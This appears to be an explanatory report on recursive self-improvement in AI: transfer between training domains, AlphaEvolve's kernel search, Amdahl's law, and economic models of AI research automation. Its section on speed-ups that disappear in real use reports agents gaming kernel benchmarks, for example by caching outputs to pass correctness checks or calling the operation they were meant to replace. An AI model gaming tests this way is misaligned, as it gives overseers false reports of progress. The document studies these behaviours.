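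Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 percent on coding and 25, 45 and 65 percent on law. The scores correlate perfectly, but perhaps only because the developer added both code and legal documents to the training data for each new model. Training the second model further on code alone might raise its coding score to 60 percent and leave its law score at 45. Epoch AI also warns that differences in release date and computing power inflate the correlations, since a large new model outperforms a small old one at almost everything.

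Anthropic's Claude models give a little support to the contingent explanation. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that they do better at software engineering and worse at math than their general index would predict. But the math gap is within one point for the recent Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Experiments that train one model in one domain and measure its ability in others give better evidence.

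### Learning mathematics from self-set code problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a loop in which one model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. The model may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. The system checks each answer by running code in Python.

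The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. If it solves a problem in a fraction r of its attempts, the reward for setting that problem is 1 − r, or zero if it always or never solves it. For example, the model earns 0.75 for setting a problem that it solves in two of eight attempts.

Training included no math problems, but Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six math benchmarks rose from 27.5 to 38.4 percent, and the average for a version specialized in coding rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent. Their average scores on three code-writing benchmarks rose by only 3.2 and 5.0 points, respectively, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.9 points on one of them, HumanEval+.

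Zhao and colleagues report that their models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in math, while models that other researchers had trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points. Part of the difference comes from the starting points. Four of those six other models began as an instruction-tuned version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 percent on math. The other two began as the same coding model that Zhao and colleagues used, and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, which is still much less than 15.2.

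When another group trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on math problems, its math average reached 38.5 percent, almost exactly the same as with self-set code problems. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 3.4 to 6.8 percent with the self-set problems and to 7.2 percent with math training. Since math training helped Llama little more, its small gain from code problems doesn't mean that learning failed to carry over. Both kinds of training probably worked mostly by drawing out mathematical ability that the Qwen models already had.

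Since the same model sets and solves the problems, it might also learn to set problems that are more useful for its own training. When Zhao and colleagues trained it only to solve problems, its math average reached 36.0 percent instead of 38.4. Learning to set problems therefore added about 2 points in this comparison, and most of the gain didn't depend on it. The variety of problems mattered more, since the average fell to 32.0 percent when the model trained only on predicting outputs.

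Later studies suggest that code training doesn't always help this much with mathematics. *ROSS* (2026) retrained models on their own attempts at problems in one domain. The models trained on math improved on every code and instruction-following test in the study, but those trained on code lost 1.8 points on one math contest while gaining 1.6 and 2.7 on two others. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several answers. Training on math answers also helped them choose between programs, but training on programs helped little with math. The paper attributes this to a noisy training signal, since a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests. The problems in *Absolute Zero* have exact answers, which may be one reason training on them helped more.

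### Training on one domain at a time

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on each of four domains (mathematics, science, logic and puzzles), with 5,000 problems per domain. They used reinforcement learning, which samples several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. The table shows the change in each test score, in percentage points.

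| Training domain | Math test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every kind of training raised every score, but very unevenly. Logic training raised math scores 94 percent as much as math training did, while math training raised logic scores only 12 percent as much as logic training did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of math in its original training but few logic problems of this kind, so almost any practice could bring out its math ability, but logic needed its own training. They didn't test this explanation.

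Some of these gains probably don't reflect better reasoning. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing should score about 25 percent. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, because it scored only around 10 percent before the math training. The training raised its score to 19.6 percent, still below guessing, so the model may mainly have learned to finish its answers in the expected form.

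Training doesn't necessarily carry over between domains that look similar. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents in some simulated environments and tested them in others. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, improved performance in the science environment SciWorld more than training in the more realistic ALFWorld did. The paper recommends training in environments that have more information to track and require more complex planning, whatever their subject.

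*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines twelve pairings of a training domain with a different test domain. Nine show an improvement over the original model. The worst result is a loss of 4.0 points in mathematics after training on database queries. These figures are statistical bounds on accuracy, not measured scores.

### When one domain's gain costs another

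The order of training can determine whether training in one domain helps or harms another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on math, its science score fell from 38.3 to 25.4 percent, about the score expected from guessing. In the reverse order, its science score reached 40.8 percent. Training on math, science and logic together produced higher science and logic scores than training on either alone, but lowered the math score by about 2 points. A self-improvement loop that spends many rounds on one domain before moving to the next could therefore lose abilities that mixed training would have kept.

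A model can also become very good in one domain without improving generally. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small models in six social settings. Marketplace training led to a strong score in that setting (0.838) but almost no average change in the other five. Calendar training caused large drops in scores on tests of Craigslist bargaining and job interviews.

The effect on other skills also depends on the training method. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compares models trained only on mathematics, some with reinforcement learning and others with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers. Reinforcement learning did less damage to other skills, but its gains outside mathematics were small.

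*ParetoRSI-Gym* tests whether AI agents can improve a model in five domains at once. In each of five rounds, an agent searches for training data, selects some, and fine-tunes a small model to imitate it. The agent then sees the model's scores on one set of benchmarks, while the researchers keep a second set for the final evaluation. The table shows how the final models' scores on the second set changed when Claude Code, running on Opus 5, chose the data.

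| Starting model | Math | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −6.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −1.8 | +5.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | −4.9 | +0.4 | +13.1 | +2.2 | +12.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | −2.4 | −4.1 | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.2 |

Math scores fell for all three models. The agent trained them on all five domains together, so the drop doesn't show that learning medicine or code harmed math. In one Olmo run, the likely cause was the math data. The agent chose short worked solutions to fit more of them into its budget, and the math score fell by 20.1 points in the first round. In the second round, the agent started again from the original model and used long solutions. The score rose above the original model's, with a seventh as many math examples.

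Some of the medical gain may also come from learning the answer format rather than medicine, because Ministral often failed to end its answers with an option letter before training.

A broad gain was hard to keep in a further run with Ministral. The second round improved math and code but left medicine 7.8 points below the original model. The agent went back to the first round's model and trained it on new medical data. The resulting model scored at least as well as the original in all five domains, although only the gains in medicine and code were clearly larger than chance would explain. The next two rounds lowered math below its original level.

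The trade-offs remained when a person chose from the data an agent had found. Ministral's math score rose by 26.8 points, but its science score fell by 8.0. The person may have chosen weak science data, so this result doesn't prove that the two domains conflict.

### Learning that stays in written knowledge

Recursa, the legal system described earlier, learns without changing any weights. Zhu and colleagues had it learn from 150 tasks in a simulated law firm with 9,288 files, then tested it on 100 other tasks. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. The share of held-out tasks solved rose from 30 to 55 percent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35 to 46 percent with Qwen3.8-Flash.

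The average share of criteria met rose much less, from 80.0 to 84.1 percent and from 83.2 to 84.4 percent. Recursa mostly turned nearly complete answers into complete ones. The 55 percent may somewhat overstate the improvement. It comes from the second round of DeepSeek's learning, although the first round's version did better on the training tasks. If the researchers chose the second round because of its held-out score, the held-out tasks were no longer a fully independent test. The first round's version still solved 48 percent of them, 18 points more than the starting system.

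Some of what Recursa learned applies only to this firm, such as a guide to its 266 legal matters. Other lessons are broader. In one task, the system had to find the firm's latest signed merger agreement that restricted the seller from seeking other buyers. Before learning, it accepted only clauses headed "No-Shop". Afterwards, it also searched for headings such as "Exclusivity" and judged each clause by its content.

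A habit like that could help with medical records or engineering documents, but Zhu and colleagues tested only legal work. The model's own abilities did not change, so any wider gain would depend on loading the written lessons for other tasks. Those lessons might help, make no difference, or distract the model with advice meant for legal work.

### What would count as a general gain

Training on a narrow domain can meet the general-gain criterion, which concerns the abilities that rise rather than the subject of the training. *Absolute Zero* is the strongest example here of a gain spreading from one domain to another, but it tested only code and mathematics, which both reward exact, step-by-step reasoning. To show that broad ability rose, researchers would also need to test quite different work, such as law, medicine and writing, before and after training.

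They would also have to decide how to treat losses. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Claude Code's best-scoring versions of its three starting models improved by an average of 2.3 points across the five domains, but two of the three clearly got worse at math. This is a broad gain if judged by the average, but not if a broad gain requires that no domain get worse.

A single index can hide the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index can rate a model from as few as four suitable scores, so a higher rating based only on coding benchmarks would not show whether the model had improved at law. Separate indexes for particular domains can show whether a model is stronger in some than in others. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a math index of 160 and a general index of 155 does better at math than on other benchmarks. A loop that produced such a gap would have made a partly narrow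 gain, even if both indexes had risen.

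## Loops that speed up a kernel or another single component

Some loops speed up one part of the process that produces models, such as a kernel that runs constantly during training, without changing a model's abilities. A faster kernel computes the same results as before, so it adds no skill in any domain, but it makes the next model cheaper to train. The improvement can therefore feed back into AI development, and the size of that effect depends largely on the component's share of the whole process.

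### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeatedly editing and testing them. To use it, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent and several other earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
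2. A language model proposes edits to the parent. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and supplies many ideas, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
3. Evaluators run the edited program, beginning with small tests that weed out faulty versions early.
4. The new program and its scores go into the database, which balances improving the best programs against keeping a variety of them.

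Building on earlier programs helps the search. When Novikov and colleagues gave the models the same starting program every time, the search did worse on both mathematical problems in the comparison.

Most of the improver is fixed, including the models' weights, the scoring function and the search procedure. But the models can also write instructions for their own prompts, and the system evolves these instructions in a separate database. Turning this feature off made the search worse on a matrix-multiplication problem.

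### A faster kernel for training Gemini

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The kernel splits each large multiplication into smaller pieces, called tiles, to balance computing against moving data. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations around the multiplication. Experts had written a rule for choosing it, and AlphaEvolve rewrote that rule. Since the rule affects only how the kernel divides the work, a bad rewrite could slow the kernel but not make its answers wrong.

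The evaluator timed each candidate rule on real TPUs. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave half of them to the search, and kept the other half to test the final rule. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average with that rule than with the experts' version. This cut Gemini's overall training time by 1 percent, and Google put the rule into production.

The search also saved engineers' time. It took days, whereas Novikov and colleagues say that such work used to take several months. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier time as weeks. This saving could speed up AI development more than the 1 percent, depending on how much of the development work is kernel tuning.

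### The limit set by a component's share

The gap between 23 percent and 1 percent follows from a formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Let a cycle take one unit of time, and let f be the share spent on the component. If the component becomes s times faster, its part shrinks from f to f/s, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The whole cycle therefore becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. The time saved is f(1 − 1/s), so the two published figures imply the kernel's share of training time:

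f = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.0535

The kernel took about 5.35 percent of training time, so even making it instant would speed up training by less than 6 percent (1/(1 − 0.0535) ≈ 1.057).

This estimate is rough because the 1 percent is probably rounded. If the true saving was between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, the kernel's share would be between about 3 and 8 percent, and training would still speed up by less than 9 percent no matter how much the kernel improved.

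Repeating the loop can't get past the limit. The table is based on the generous assumption that AlphaEvolve makes the kernel another 23 percent faster in every cycle.

| Cycles | Speed of the kernel | Gain in training speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 1.8% |
| 5 | 2.8 times | 3.6% |
| 10 | 7.9 times | 4.9% |
| 20 | 63 times | 5.6% |
| No end | no limit | 5.7% |

Each cycle saves only 81 percent as much time as the one before. The improver is as good in the twentieth cycle as in the first, but there is less time left to save. A real kernel would stop improving much sooner, because a chip can perform a limited number of operations per second.

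The limit is lower still if the cycle includes everything between one model and the next. If training took half of that time, the kernel would take up less than 3 percent of the cycle, and speeding it up could save no more than that.

### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. An optimizing compiler also makes the program faster without changing what it computes. Programmers can write such a compiler in the language it compiles and then use it to compile itself, which suggests that each faster version might produce a still faster one.

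Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, explains that an optimizing compiler can speed itself up only once by compiling its own source code, because the improvements "do not improve its ability to improve itself". The faster compiler applies the same optimizations as the old one, so compiling the same source code again produces exactly the same program.

He also considers a compiler that has more possible optimizations to try than it has time for. A faster version would get through more of them before its time ran out. If the first pass makes the compiler 20 percent faster, the extra searching raises the total to 24 percent, then 24.8, and it levels off at 25. In general, if the first gain is g and every gain leads to another one k times as large, the total is

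g + gk + gk² + … = g/(1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. Here g is 20 percent and k is 0.2. If k were 1 or more, the total would have no limit.

The feedback from AlphaEvolve's kernel is much weaker than in this example. A faster training kernel can help the search only indirectly, by making the next Gemini cheaper to train. That model might then suggest better edits. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models, so this feedback is possible in principle.

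Suppose that Google spends the saved 1 percent on extra training, and that this makes the next search 1 percent more productive. A search that would have saved 1 percent of training time now saves 1.01 percent. The extra 0.01 percentage points are a hundredth of the original gain, so k is about 0.01. These figures are invented, but k would stay far below 1 even if the extra training helped ten times as much.

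Yudkowsky supposed that computers give people a 10 percent advantage on various problems. In the comments on his essay, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that the effect was so small. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is "reinvestable improvement", the part that goes into making better tools. By that standard, the 23 percent is a poor measure of the kernel loop, because little of it goes into the next improvement.

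### What would keep the loop going

A loop could get past the limit on one kernel by moving to other components. AlphaEvolve has already worked on several. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, and it made an attention kernel 32 percent faster for a model already in use. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system is now a regular tool for designing TPUs.

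The same update reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. If so, the changes must have affected work that took at least half of the training time, because even eliminating a smaller share wouldn't double the speed. Google DeepMind gives no details of the test, so it is hard to know how efficient Klarna's original code was.

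Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which Claude must make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude can rewrite the entire program. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

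A program that runs 52 times faster takes less than 2 percent of its original time, so Mythos Preview's changes must have reached parts of the code that accounted for at least 98 percent of the running time. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that people shouldn't read it as a real-world training speed-up. Production code that engineers have tuned for years would leave much less room.

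The test is more useful as a measure of improvers. Every model starts from the same code, so the results are close to a comparison of g(S, I) for one system S and a series of improvers, provided the models also had similar budgets. The rise from 3 to 52 times is therefore evidence that the newer Claude is far better at improving training code. It doesn't establish that a loop produced that skill, because Anthropic doesn't attribute the skill to training code that older Claude models had sped up.

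Working on more components raises the limit, but the gains would sustain themselves only if they also made the improver better. One approach is to train the model that writes the kernels, as the 2026 paper *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* does with reinforcement learning. This kind of loop would sustain itself only if the resulting kernels saved enough computing power to train a noticeably better kernel writer.

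Allowing the improver to change isn't enough either. EURISKO could even rewrite the rules it used to rewrite its other rules. Yudkowsky notes that it still "ran out of steam", because its improvements didn't lead to enough new ones.

Current loops still depend partly on people to keep making progress. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents write GPU kernels, and no person reviews or edits the code. But when the search stalls, people direct the agents toward more aggressive strategies or supply important references that the agents failed to find.

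### Speed-ups that disappear in real use

The formula holds only if a component that runs s times faster in a test also runs s times faster inside the full system. Many kernel speed-ups don't carry over in this way, but AlphaEvolve's did, since Novikov and colleagues report a reduction in Gemini's actual training time.

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repeatedly rewrote kernels from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing faster versions of standard operations. The study used 43 tasks, and each run lasted 100 steps. During the search, the agent saw only how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a full training workload and measured training speed.

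Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving its purpose. A kernel optimization counted as reward hacking if it made the kernel faster in isolation but either training was no faster or the test failed. This was true of 73.8 percent of the optimizations. Without countermeasures, the rate was 70.5 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

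The gap between success in isolation and success in training grew with longer searches, from 26.4 points at step 10 to 57.8 points at step 100. In a long kernel loop, the real gains may therefore get smaller while a growing share of the measured gains is false.

Some of these kernels were wrong for training. The full text, which the researchers reprint in *SpecBench* (2026), gives examples of edits that can raise the isolated score, such as specializing a kernel for a few input shapes or disabling gradients. Training uses gradients to adjust a model's weights, so a kernel without them can be useless for training even if its output is right.

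Other kernels may have been real improvements to operations that take up little of the training time. If an operation takes 1 percent of training time, making it 23 percent faster raises training speed by less than 0.2 percent, which ordinary variation in timing could easily hide. Zhao and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish this case from cheating. The 73.8 percent figure is therefore better evidence that isolated speed-ups predict training speed poorly than that the agents cheated nearly three quarters of the time.

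Direct evidence of exploits comes from elsewhere. In early runs of *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, some reported speed-ups exceeded 1,000-fold. A kernel could pass the correctness checks by saving its outputs the first time it ran and returning them on later runs instead of repeating the work. The researchers then added rules against such tricks to every agent's initial prompt. During the GPT-5 training, some answers called the standard operation they were supposed to replace, and others defined a new kernel that the program never used.

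Asking agents to check their own work has had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues had the models review their search history for signs of reward hacking whenever the score rose. This lowered the rate of reward hacking on KernelBench from 78.5 to 59.1 percent, but the rate rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on the programming contests in ALE-Bench. Srikanth and colleagues report that reward hacking on kernel tasks declined over successive versions of their agent, even though their loop didn't select for this.

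### How the three criteria apply

AlphaEvolve's kernel search meets the retained-gain criterion because the programs it keeps become the starting points for later edits. However, the search improves a rule for choosing tile sizes, so it counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI) only if that rule is part of the AI system. Arguably it is, since the rule helps train Gemini, and Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's edits. The self-compiling compiler barely meets the retained-gain criterion, because its second pass produces no further gain to keep.

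A kernel that sped up the proposing model would meet the improver criterion only if the budget were measured in time, and the same is true of faster processors. The training kernel affects the improver only through the next model, and nobody has reported a comparison that isolates that effect. The evolving prompts could also produce an improver gain, but the experiment that switched them off didn't compare an earlier and a later improver from the same start. On the published evidence, AlphaEvolve's kernel work doesn't meet the criterion. Yudkowsky's time-limited compiler does meet it on a fixed time budget, though its gains soon level off.

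The kernel loop doesn't meet the general-gain criterion by itself, since a model trained with the new kernel on the same data for the same number of steps should have the same abilities. The saved time could allow about 1 percent more training. Unlike a better coding tool, extra training might improve the model in many domains, but probably by too little for any benchmark to detect.

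## The argument that narrow loops matter when the domain is AI research

Some products of AI research, such as a new training method, can make the model itself better, which a faster kernel does not. Suppose a system is good at designing and running machine-learning experiments but useless at everything else, and it finds a method that lets a model learn twice as much from the same text. Because the text covers law, medicine and poetry, the next model gets better at all three, even though the system that found the method knows nothing about them. If the system also uses the method to train its own successor, the successor may be a better AI researcher and find another method sooner.

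A loop like this would rely on a narrow skill, AI research, to produce models that are better at many things. Whether it could work depends on how narrow a skill AI research is, whether the gains speed up research enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ones, and whether the resulting models do improve that broadly.

### Where the argument comes from

Good began with a machine that surpasses people at everything, including designing machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with popularizing the term "recursive self-improvement" by extending Good's argument. In Yudkowsky's account, an intelligence explosion occurs when effort spent on improving thought speeds up the returns from further effort of that kind.

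In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider systems that can do every task in AI research and development, which they call ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). Such systems could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, but the definition doesn't require them to practice law or diagnose illness. They ask whether ASARA could make AI progress faster and faster by improving software while the stock of chips stays fixed.

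The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes AI progress in stages. The first is a superhuman coder, which outperforms the best engineers at the programming that AI research requires. The next is a superhuman AI researcher, which can also decide what to try. The last stage is systems that surpass people at every kind of mental work. In this sequence, general superiority results from the loop, whereas Good assumed it at the start.

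### One skill or several

AI research involves at least four kinds of work. Researchers write code, design experiments that can distinguish real improvements from luck, and judge which ideas are worth testing, an ability they often call taste. They also collect useful data and recognize good answers, which requires knowledge of the fields where a general model will be used.

A system could be excellent at some of these and poor at others. The evidence on taste is mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one study found that people rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, while another found weaknesses in both taste and execution. Ratings are weak evidence of taste because an idea can sound promising and then fail when someone tries it.

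If AI takes over only the coding, human researchers can spend more time on the rest of the research, as Eth and Davidson point out. But that remaining work would limit the overall speed-up, just as the rest of training limited the gain from speeding up the kernel. The step from coder to researcher in *AI 2027* is therefore large, and a loop that improves only coding might never produce an AI that can do the rest of the research.

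Knowledge of other fields is the part of the bundle that casts the most doubt on the idea of a narrow researcher. Engineers can often improve a model's medical ability without studying medicine, by improving how the model learns from medical text. Choosing that text without medical knowledge is harder. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, an agent favored short worked solutions, which caused a large drop in one model's math score. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, an AI researcher needs either broad knowledge or access to people who have it.

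An AI company can pay doctors and lawyers to write and grade examples. The researcher can then stay narrow, because the breadth comes from outside the loop. But the loop can go only as fast as the experts do.

### Whether AI research takes general intelligence

François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. In the summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet calls intelligence "situational", denies that general intelligence exists, and places much of human intelligence in civilization instead of the brain. On this view, people's surroundings limit what they can achieve more than their brains do.

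Denying that general intelligence exists does little to weaken the AI-research argument. If every kind of intelligence is specialized, skill at designing AI systems is specialized too, and a system could have it without being good at everything. Chollet's point about surroundings is a stronger objection, because a brilliant AI researcher with no computing power, data or colleagues would make little progress.

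Chollet also argues from experience that no single human brain can design an intelligence greater than its own, because otherwise, "over billions of trials, it would have already occurred" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). But most of those billions of people never tried, and nobody had a programmable computer to try with until the 20th century. Groups have also made most of the progress on AI.

An automated research effort would resemble a group more than a single brain. Eth and Davidson estimate that, within a few years, a company with enough computing power to train a leading model could run many millions of copies of it. These copies could read the existing literature and divide up the work. But copies of one model may make the same mistakes, so a million of them could be much less useful than a million different researchers.

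The earlier objection that improving a mind takes general intelligence applies to AI research too, since today's research agents run on general-purpose language models. As before, their general ability doesn't have to rise with each cycle, as long as it is enough for the next discovery. A loop can therefore be narrow in what it selects for even if the system inside it is general.

### Testing ideas when taste is missing

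Research taste reduces the number of experiments needed to find an idea that works, so a system without it can compensate by running more of them. Suppose an experienced researcher needs five experiments on average to find a working idea, and the system needs 50. If each experiment costs $100, the researcher spends $500 per working idea and the system spends $5,000, which is less than many researchers earn in a week. If each experiment involves training a large model for $1 million, the researcher spends $5 million and the system spends $50 million.

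The system also gets more false successes. If every useless idea has a 5 percent chance of passing the test by luck, the system's 50 ideas produce about 2.5 false successes for each real one, and the researcher's five produce 0.2. Repeating the test on the ideas that passed would eliminate most of the false ones with little extra testing. But an idea that passed by exploiting a flaw in the test, as many of the kernels did, will pass again.

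Measurement can therefore replace taste best where tests take few resources and are hard to exploit. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with running models efficiently, where checking results takes few resources, than with designing new architectures, where it takes many. They also think research agents might make steady progress on benchmarks but be less effective at major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new environments.

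Experiments on small models would do more to replace researchers' taste if their results predicted results for large models. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues report estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress in pretraining was about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. Some improvements evidently help mainly in large models, so a loop that tested ideas only on small ones would discard them.

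### What happens when one research input improves

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that research requires experiments, so AI could supply unlimited research labor and still run short of computing power. The strength of this objection depends on how well labor can replace computing power.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A low value means that the inputs work like a recipe, so extra flour is useless without extra eggs. A high value means that more of one can largely make up for a lack of the other. For research labor L and experimental computing power E, both set to 1 at the start and equally weighted, a standard formula is

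output = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose AI makes the labor ten times better and the computing power stays the same. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises about 1.8 times:

1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8

If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and output rises about 4.3 times:

(0.5 × √10 + 0.5 × 1)² ≈ 4.3

The difference grows as the labor improves further.

| Elasticity σ | Labor 10 times better | Labor 100 times better | Labor improves without limit |
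|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even a perfect automated researcher could only double the pace of progress. At 2, better researchers would keep increasing the pace. The equal weights are also an assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labor's weight is one third, the tenfold improvement would multiply output by only 1.4 at an elasticity of 0.5, and by 3.0 at 2.

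Nobody has a reliable estimate of the elasticity for AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer it from how companies responded to changes in relative prices, but their results were inconclusive, partly because researchers don't know whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and computing power. As a cheaper alternative, they propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. This survey would probably need very precise answers. Under the formula with equal weights, doubling the researchers raises output by 33 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46 percent at 2, a difference managers could easily miss. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the two cases better, although managers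 have no experience of such a change.

### Replies to the computing-power objection

Eth and Davidson reply that better software lets each experiment use less computing power, so the effective supply of computing power can rise even if the number of chips doesn't. Suppose the labor becomes ten times better and each experiment needs only a third as much computing power. Output then grows by a factor of 4.6 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0 at an elasticity of 2, so the low elasticity matters much less than before.

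The reply fails if useful experiments have to scale with leading models. If an experiment must use a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run, and a company's chips limit that run, more efficient algorithms make each experimental model more capable but don't allow more experiments. The estimate of the elasticity therefore depends heavily on how large useful experiments must be.

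Automated researchers could also get more from each experiment by catching errors before it runs, stopping it once the answer is clear, and analyzing the results more thoroughly. They could work more on prompts and scaffolds, which take relatively little computing power to test. Eth and Davidson admit that such workarounds might slow progress, and they don't claim to have settled the objection.

Training time is another obstacle, because a new model may take months to train however clever its designers are. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. A 30-fold gain could make training three times faster and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model more capable. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can head toward infinity at a fixed date only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks toward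 zero. A loop that always took at least a month could not grow this way, though it could still be explosive in the ordinary sense.

### Whether progress speeds up or fizzles out

Even with enough computing power, progress could slow because the easy discoveries come first. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a simple model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. Once the researchers have written enough papers to double their efficiency, twice as many copies can run on the same chips. Whether progress slows depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for each doubling grows.

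| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, if they triple | Months | Papers needed, if they rise by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Progress fizzles out in the first case and speeds up in the second. In the model, the second case would lead to infinitely many doublings within eight months, though physical limits would end the process before then. The dividing line between the two cases is where the number of papers needed doubles, which exactly cancels the doubling of the researchers.

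For real research, Eth and Davidson use r, the number of times software doubles in effectiveness when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1. Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. After considering other fields and gains that such figures leave out, Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power was also growing during the historical period, so their estimate leaves open whether progress would speed up.

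The simple model also assumes that its researchers multiply without becoming more capable, so the loop produces more of the same minds without broadening their abilities. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes this point about a similar model, calling the result an efficiency explosion or "labour explosion" and treating it as something of a lower bound. Eth and Davidson do count improvements in capability when they estimate r, by asking how large an efficiency gain would be equally useful. But a rise in r measured this way wouldn't show which abilities had improved.

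### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disputed term RSI and ask instead when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labor or training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Let algorithmic efficiency be the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. The condition is

d + p × q > 1

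Each letter is a percentage response to a 1 percent increase in something else:

- d is the direct response of the pace of algorithmic progress to the efficiency already achieved, which shows whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder.
- p is the response of that pace to AI capability.
- q is the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.

The loop runs through p and q. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds more algorithms. Since p and q are multiplied, a low value of either weakens the whole loop. If d is 0.4, p is 0.5 and q is 1, then d + pq is 0.9, and progress slows down even though AI is speeding up the research. Raising p to 0.7 would bring the sum to 1.1.

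To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The available data suggest that a 2.7-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so a proportional rise in effort brings the same proportional rise in efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points would have to raise research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15 percent per point.

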